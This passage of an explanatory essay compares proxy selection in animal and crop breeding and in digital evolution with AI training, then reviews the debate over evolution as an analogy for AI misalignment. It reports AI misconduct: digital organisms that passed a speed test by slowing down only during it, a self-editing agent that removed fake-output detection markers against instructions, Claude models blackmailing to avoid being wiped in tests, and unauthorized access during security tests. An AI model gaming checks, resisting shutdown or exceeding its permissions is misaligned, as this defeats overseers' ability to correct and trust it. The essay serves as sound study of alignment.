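| Eggs per day while alive | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen, counting hens that died | 91 | 237 |

Egg output rose mostly because the hens lived about twice as long. By the sixth generation, the selected hens' annual death rate was no higher than the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens living alone.

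Muir did not breed a second line from the most productive individuals, so this experiment can't show what that would have done. But a commercial breeding company had been doing something similar, selecting hens for about 20 years on their output in single-bird cages (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). Researchers compared the company's birds with Muir's line and with an unselected line from the company's original stock.

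| Line | Egg output when housed alone | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected on individual output | Highest | 89% |
| Selected by whole cages | Middle | 20% |
| Unselected | Lowest | 54% |

In the cages of 12, Muir's hens also laid the most eggs. The company's selection had worked by its own criterion, but its hens did worse when housed together than their unselected relatives did. The researchers left beaks untrimmed and lights bright, so these death rates are higher than they would be on a farm. The company may also have changed its birds in other ways over 20 years.

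*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains such results by pointing out that the most productive hens in a coop are also the ones that peck and kill the others. That can't be the whole explanation for the company's hens, because a hen that lives alone gains nothing by pecking. Perhaps some genes that raise output also make hens more aggressive. Aggression could also have increased by chance, since nothing in the criterion selected against it.

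### Effects on neighbours

A hen's genes affect her own record and the records of her cage-mates. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, add these effects together. For a cage of n hens:

total effect = effect on own record + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 2 fewer. A breeder who picks the best individual layers will spread the gene. Once every hen has it, each gains 10 eggs from her own copy and loses 16 because of her cage-mates' copies, so she lays 6 fewer than before. A breeder who compares whole cages will reject the gene because it lowers the cage's total output.

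Selecting individuals backfires when the genes that help an animal do enough harm to its neighbours. Ellen and colleagues used measured genetic effects to predict how one generation of selection would change hens' survival. In one crossbred population, picking the longest-lived hens from cages of unrelated birds would shorten average survival by 8 days. In a purebred population, where genes for long life did not tend to harm cage-mates, the same method would lengthen it by about 10 days. Choosing mink with few bite marks would also tend to produce gentler animals, because mink that bite more get bitten more.

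The choice of companions can matter as much as the selection criterion. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selected two sets of quail for weight in the same way but caged one set with relatives and the other with random companions. Weight rose ten times as fast over the generations in the set caged with relatives, and fewer of those birds died (6.6 per cent against 8.5). As Hamilton's rule would suggest, selection does less to favour quail that take food from their companions when the companions are relatives.

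Farmers had the same problem with wheat. According to *Evolutionary and ecological perspectives on the wheat phenotype*, until the end of the eighteenth century they measured yield as seeds harvested per seed sown. Tall, branching plants with large roots do well by this measure because they take light, water and nutrients from their neighbours. Farmers now measure the weight of grain per area of land, which favours plants that compete less.

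*Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy* attributes the disagreement between the two measures to the same process as in the model forest of tall trees. Strong competitors take over the field, but then produce fewer seeds per plant than those they displaced.

The agronomist C. M. Donald therefore proposed breeding "communal" plants that were short and upright, with few side shoots. The short wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution had many of these traits, as *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars* notes. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* found that a modern wheat also grew fewer extra roots in response to its neighbours than an old variety did. The paper suggests that breeders had unknowingly practised group selection, and that this produced much of the increase in yields. But comparing old and new varieties can't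 show how much of the increase came from weaker competition, because breeders changed many other things over the same period, and short, stiff stems also keep heavy ears of grain from falling over.

### Milk and fertility

A criterion can also leave out other traits of the same animal. In the second half of the twentieth century, dairy breeders selected mainly for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that average yearly output per cow rose from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, but that cows in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive.

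Researchers at the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected from 1964 and bred another for milk. Milk yield rose and fertility fell in the line bred for milk, as they did nationally, while both stayed the same in the unselected line. Feed and farm practices were the same for both lines, so selection for milk is the obvious cause of the difference.

Breeders had ignored fertility on purpose because they expected better management to make up for any loss, but it did not, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. They eventually changed the criterion. Since 1994, Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in the index they use to rank breeding animals, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. In the United States, pregnancy rates have risen since 2000,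 and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* credits both the new selection goals and better management.

Breeders also need a proxy for fertility. American breeders use the *daughter pregnancy rate*, which they calculate from how long a bull's daughters take to become pregnant. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* points out that several traits can raise it. Some cows ovulate sooner after calving or need fewer inseminations. Others show more obvious signs of heat, so farm workers are more likely to notice and inseminate them. A breeder who uses this rate to select cows that conceive easily may therefore get some whose heat is only easier to notice.

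### Digital evolution

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. Programmers call the scoring rule a *fitness function*, although it measures what they want rather than reproduction. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories from researchers in the field, many about designs that scored well without doing what anyone wanted. They picked the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

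In one case, Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced small creatures that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. They had a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. When the simulation began, they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. The fall counted as a jump because the foot had started as the lowest block.

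Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms that copied themselves and competed for room. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

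Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. Organisms had now evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, which gave them a good chance of being slow during the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

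This could happen without any organism understanding the test. The test deleted mutants that were fast while it was running, and selection outside the test favoured those that were fast at other times. Any mutation that made an organism slow during the test and fast otherwise could spread.

The problem also affects systems that evolve repairs for faulty programs. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave one such system, GenProg, a faulty program for sorting numbers and scored each repair by whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

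### Programs that rewrite themselves

More recent systems use language models to write the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of working agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to create a new agent. The system scores the new agent on more problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

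Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. To check whether it had merely found tricks that worked on that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested it on another, Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 per cent of the problems and the original agent solved 14.2 per cent. An agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain in the reverse test, solving 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench compared with the original agent's 20 per cent. Most of the first agent's improvement therefore looks like real skill.

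A separate experiment did produce an exploit. The language model sometimes wrote a fake record of running a tool, such as a test program, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to evolve agents that prevented this. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted them as a sign of fakery.

One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after two rounds of changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the scoring program could no longer detect fake records, though the model still produced them. Another agent scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that exploits were more common when the agents could see it.

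Krcah's creatures depended on random mutations to produce a body that benefited from toppling. Here a language model wrote the change after reading records of earlier attempts, so an exploit could appear much sooner. The experiment doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check or removed the markers while tidying the code. Selection on the score would favour the agent either way.

Later systems have changed what they select on and what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Biologists use similar long-run measures of fitness, but this score would not penalize a trick that the descendants inherit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. The more of its own system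 an agent can edit, the more important it is to prevent it from changing how it is scored.

### When does maximizing a proxy do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general answer using a mathematical model. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources mean they can't all be high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of these attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy's value.

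If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then go up, so the process could not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they add the four together. The squares of the four values can't total more than 100. Suppose that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and that no value can fall below zero. With invented starting values, the site might go through these stages:

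| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total value rises with it at first, then falls below where it began.

The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value will eventually fall below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Compactness concerns the states that resources would allow if attributes had no minimum values. For any chosen level of value, the states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a change in any direction must eventually become either impossible or too harmful. Diminishing returns can produce compactness,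 because each further gain in one attribute then adds less value for the resources it uses.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee harm in an actual case, because the minimum values may prevent it. If the website had started with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, maximizing the proxy would have left it better off, at 14.1. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet maximizing a proxy can plainly do harm in such a world. Neth proposes two other conditions:

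- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

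The website in the table meets the second condition, since it starts at 18 and can score at most about 17.3 without diversity. Neth's conditions are easier to accept than compactness, because they require only that something outside the proxy matters enough. But they don't determine how soon the harm arrives, and a proxy may be useful for a long time before then.

The model fits dairy breeding well, where the proxy includes milk but not fertility. It fits the agent that removed the markers less well, because that agent changed how the researchers measured success rather than raising one valuable thing at the expense of another.

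Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the machine can keep the attributes missing from the proxy constant, any gain in a well-designed proxy is a real gain. People can also update the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes where further improvement adds the most value for the resources used. The second remedy works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

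Neth objects that updating the proxy in this way requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each matters, and they use proxies because they usually can't. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. Even this can be hard to follow, because harm may take time to appear and may have other causes. Although dairy researchers could rule out many other causes by looking at the unselected cows in Minnesota, American cows still became less fertile for decades.

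## What does natural selection show about training AI systems?

The dairy breeders got the milk they selected for and lost fertility, which their criterion left out. People who train AI systems can also choose a criterion that leaves out something they want. Even with a good criterion, a system could score well during training and later turn out to be pursuing something else. Some researchers cite human evolution as proof of this danger, because selection favoured people who left many descendants, and many of those descendants now use contraception.

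### Outer and inner alignment

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers choose how to score the network's outputs, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them all slightly in whichever direction improves the score.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named two conditions that training has to meet. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective, which is whatever the score measures, matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective rather than some other goal.

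A trained system need not have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for a system that searches for ways to reach a goal it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because a person searched for the shape that would work. A network that sorts pictures generally isn't one either. A network that compared plans and picked the best would be an optimizer. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, after the Greek for "below", because another optimizer, the training process, produced it.

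*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes and scores a point for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn exactly the same points. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the program may still navigate expertly, but to a red object instead of a door. The paper also describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal.

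Hubinger and colleagues also use human evolution as an example. To a first approximation, selection favours inclusive fitness, and it produced brains that can plan. But people rarely plan to make their alleles more common, and someone who decides not to have children may have very low inclusive fitness. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this only an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One weakness is that natural selection is not an optimizer by their own narrow definition.

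### Selection without a designer

In an outer failure, the criterion doesn't capture what its designer wanted. Natural selection has no designer, so people who don't pursue fitness can illustrate only an inner failure. Breeding and digital evolution are better evidence about outer failures, because somebody chose the criterion. Krcah's simulated creatures, for example, had no goals that could have been wrong. They toppled because toppling was scored as a jump.

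Some results about natural selection bear on outer alignment when developers make AI systems compete. In the model forest, competition for light lowered average seed output. Similarly, suppose a developer wants trading programs to raise overall earnings but rewards each one for out-earning its rivals. The programs could lower everyone's earnings, even if each one faithfully pursues its score, because the developer chose the wrong criterion.

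### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are the best-known defenders of the comparison between evolution and AI training. They made it in essays in 2022 and again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For a very long time, selection favoured human ancestors by a single standard, inclusive fitness.
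2. The humans it produced don't aim at fitness. They want food, sex, friendship and many other things that used to go along with it.
3. The mismatch did little harm to fitness until humans became capable enough to invent things like contraception.
4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever scores well in training, so an AI will end up wanting things that went along with high scores, and nobody can predict which.
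5. Those wants will come apart from what the developers intended once the AI is powerful enough to change its surroundings.
6. By then the AI will be able to resist correction, so developers have to get its goals right at the first attempt. If they don't, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

"Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about the argument, quotes the essay in which he predicts that this leap will show that the AI's alignment is "shallow".

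The steps about humans support the weak claim that a process can select minds by some criterion and produce minds that don't aim at it. Humans are an example, and one example is enough to establish this. The maze program shows the same thing without any biology. The steps about AI amount to the much stronger claim that anything like present training will by default produce goals different enough from ours to be disastrous.

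In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two similar claims. The first is that people regularly trade off fitness against other things they value, which he hopes nobody will dispute. The second is that the future would be bad if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, and he expects more disagreement about that.

### Was fitness ever the target?

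Critics of the argument often dispute its premise that natural selection has a fixed objective. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait keeps changing. When factory soot blackened trees in England, birds overlooked dark peppered moths, so selection favoured them. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again. By contrast, a developer who trains a network to recognize cats rewards the same thing throughout training.

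On this view, selection gave people particular wants, including a wish for their children to survive, and most people still have them. People without children have usually given more weight to other wants that selection gave them. Evolution would then be mild evidence that training for something specific works, and that the result lasts even when abilities grow enormously.

The critics are right that selection does not hold one trait constant as its target, but the comparison is still useful when conditions change. The best move in chess also depends on the opponent, and a developer can still reward a chess program for winning. Selection can favour rules for dealing with change, as it did in cats that grow thicker fur in the cold. The most general such rule would be to work out what leaves the most descendants and do it. Human minds don't follow that rule, so the weak claim still holds.

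The objection weakens the strong claim more. If developers can directly reward what they want, training an AI is like selecting people who care for their children, which worked fairly well. If they can reward only something correlated with it, such as approval from people who rate the AI's answers, the comparison with fitness is closer.

### Do genes compare with parameters?

Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that selection never shaped minds directly. An animal's brain changes billions of times as it learns, but most of what it learned disappears when it dies. Selection changes only the genes, which set up the brain and its ways of learning, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself.

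Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and none of what the animal learns in its lifetime, so selection has only coarse control over motives. They think gradient descent is more like a person's learning than like evolution. The two comparisons match up the parts differently:

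| In biology | In the argument from evolution | In the critics' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The search for better network designs and training methods |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The chosen design and training method |
| A person's learning | What the system does after training | Gradient descent |

Pope adds that each person learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern humans are like two networks trained separately on different data, not one network moved to new surroundings. The difference between them is therefore weak evidence of how a single network will behave in a setting it wasn't trained in.

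This is a strong objection to estimating an AI's misbehaviour from the size of the gap between human wants and fitness. But the rewards themselves can still be flawed. Selection built the brain's rewards, which make sugar pleasant, and people learn what to want partly from them. In the critics' comparison, the liking for sweet things looks like an outer failure, since the reward stands in for energy but may not match it. Developers also have to choose rewards, and theirs can be just as imperfect.

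Developers do have advantages that selection lacked. The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out in a 2025 review of the book that developers try to make AI systems behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas selection had no aim of producing creatures that would maximize fitness in them. Developers can also test a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly examine its internal workings.

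To illustrate how reliably learning can shape values, Barnett and colleagues describe a child raised where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to think so too. But natural selection has already equipped a human child's brain to learn from other people and to care about their approval. The example shows that training can work well on that kind of learner, and the two sides disagree, in part, about whether a neural network is one.

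### Why humans leapt ahead

Pope also offers a different explanation for the human leap in abilities: humans began to pass on learning that had previously been lost with each generation. Suppose, conservatively, that a brain makes two changes a second. In a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion, while selection makes one adjustment to the genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

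Developers already use most of their computing power to train the network, so Pope sees no comparable untapped reserve. He thinks progress could still become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research, but he expects most alignment methods to keep working through such advances because developers can test them along the way.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this account is misleading about evolutionary history. Other species also pass on some of what they learn. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. Passing on learning therefore can't fully explain the human leap.

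Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration, because evolution's mechanism doesn't apply. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every comparison with a past case. The objection seems right, but a comparison should still count for less once we know the mechanisms differ.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed in 2025 that human evolution is not a great analogy for training AI. He still expected trouble from future systems that keep learning on their own, because they may discover options that nobody considered when designing their motives.

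### Have humans failed by selection's standard?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans, because intelligence enormously increased the number of humans and therefore the number of copies of their genes. Cannell adds that if intelligent brains often worked against genetic fitness, we should expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and we don't.

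Human population growth is weak evidence because it measures the success of the species, not of any allele against its rivals. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, since a species whose intelligence reduced its reproduction could have died out long before it built anything.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2024 that people are surprisingly loyal to natural selection in its broadest sense, in which it favours whatever tends to keep existing. Most people want their families and societies to last. This describes many people fairly well, but it is a much easier standard to meet than maximizing fitness.

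Humans do badly by that stricter standard, as the small families in the Uppsala records show. Whether the comparison is reassuring therefore depends on how much developers need from AI. An AI that let people survive in large numbers but gave their other interests little weight would meet Cannell's measure of success, though almost no one else's.

### From a gap to a catastrophe

Even a large gap between an AI's goals and its developers' wishes would not by itself show that everyone will die, and Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have little evidence for that further claim. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists examples of AI systems behaving badly, such as blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Yudkowsky and Soares think these are signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviors are rare and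 that they are familiar human vices.

The reply is good evidence against the word "alien", but human motives are not necessarily safe. Many people with ordinary ambition and selfishness would be dangerous if they had enough power and nobody could remove them.

The two sides also disagree about how much an AI's good behaviour reveals about its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say it reveals little, because developers trained the AI until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The comparison is only partly fair, because the colleague, unlike the AI, wasn't trained to appear generous. Still, if no behaviour could count in an AI's favour, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would be impossible to test.

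The claim that developers have only one attempt depends on a sudden jump from weak AI to unstoppable AI. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between the two, and use Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers could find and correct faults during that period. This would help most with faults that appear early, and least with a system that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave.

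### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a separate argument from evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ from one another, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more widely than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside a network during training. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain influence, deceive people and resist being switched off. Such systems could spread even if nobody wanted them to have these traits.

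Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine* that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum. They use a scheme by Peter Godfrey-Smith that ranks cases of selection by features such as how faithfully things copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design. Computer viruses are a marginal case because, although the most infectious ones survive, they often don't mutate.

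Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to the breeding of domestic animals than to natural selection. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones, as they did with dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

The caged hens show that human choice is not enough to prevent selfish behaviour, because the company that bred them ignored each hen's effects on its neighbours. Something similar could happen among competing firms if an AI agent that ignores safety limits earns its owner more but costs the other firms even more in total. Each owner gains by switching to such an agent, but all are worse off once everyone has switched. Laws that make owners pay for the harm would remove the advantage. Whether competition favours selfish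 AI systems therefore depends heavily on what buyers reward and who pays for the harm.

### How alignment training carries over

Researchers can now train AI systems and test how far the results carry over to new situations, so they no longer have to rely on analogies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude, the company's AI model, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests. In one, a model learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge is having an affair, and it can try to save itself by blackmailing him.

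The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which it behaved well. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
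| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More training of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, but training on them changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself and could use tools such as email. This training also gave the best results on a broader set of checks for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

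Training on documents about that statement and on stories about admirable AI characters also helped. In one set of experiments, training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training in which the researchers rewarded the model for harmless behaviour.

These results show that good behaviour in training can fail to carry over to new situations, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. Other training carried over surprisingly well, as critics of Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and the researchers found out which kind did by trying several.

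The probable cause of the blackmail also differs from anything in human evolution. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training left gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits better with Barnett and colleagues' view that AI systems pick up human faults than with the idea that they develop unpredictable alien drives.

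The experiments measured behaviour, so they can't establish whether a model has goals or what those goals are. They mostly used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found further evidence that fixes can carry over to new settings. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in other models. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, which made them easier to correct than faults nobody has noticed.

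Behaviour outside such experiments has been less reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorized actions on the internet. The company had turned off some safeguards for the tests. It attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults survived training that was supposed to prevent them, though a model can have them without a hidden plan against humanity.

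Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, finds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over widely, but the team's finding suggests that developers can't yet count on this happening.

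Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely it is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), the lead author of the 2019 paper, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* calls the tools for controlling how models generalize "very crude". Its guess is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

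Testing may also become harder. Developers now catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers will increasingly need to examine activity inside the network.
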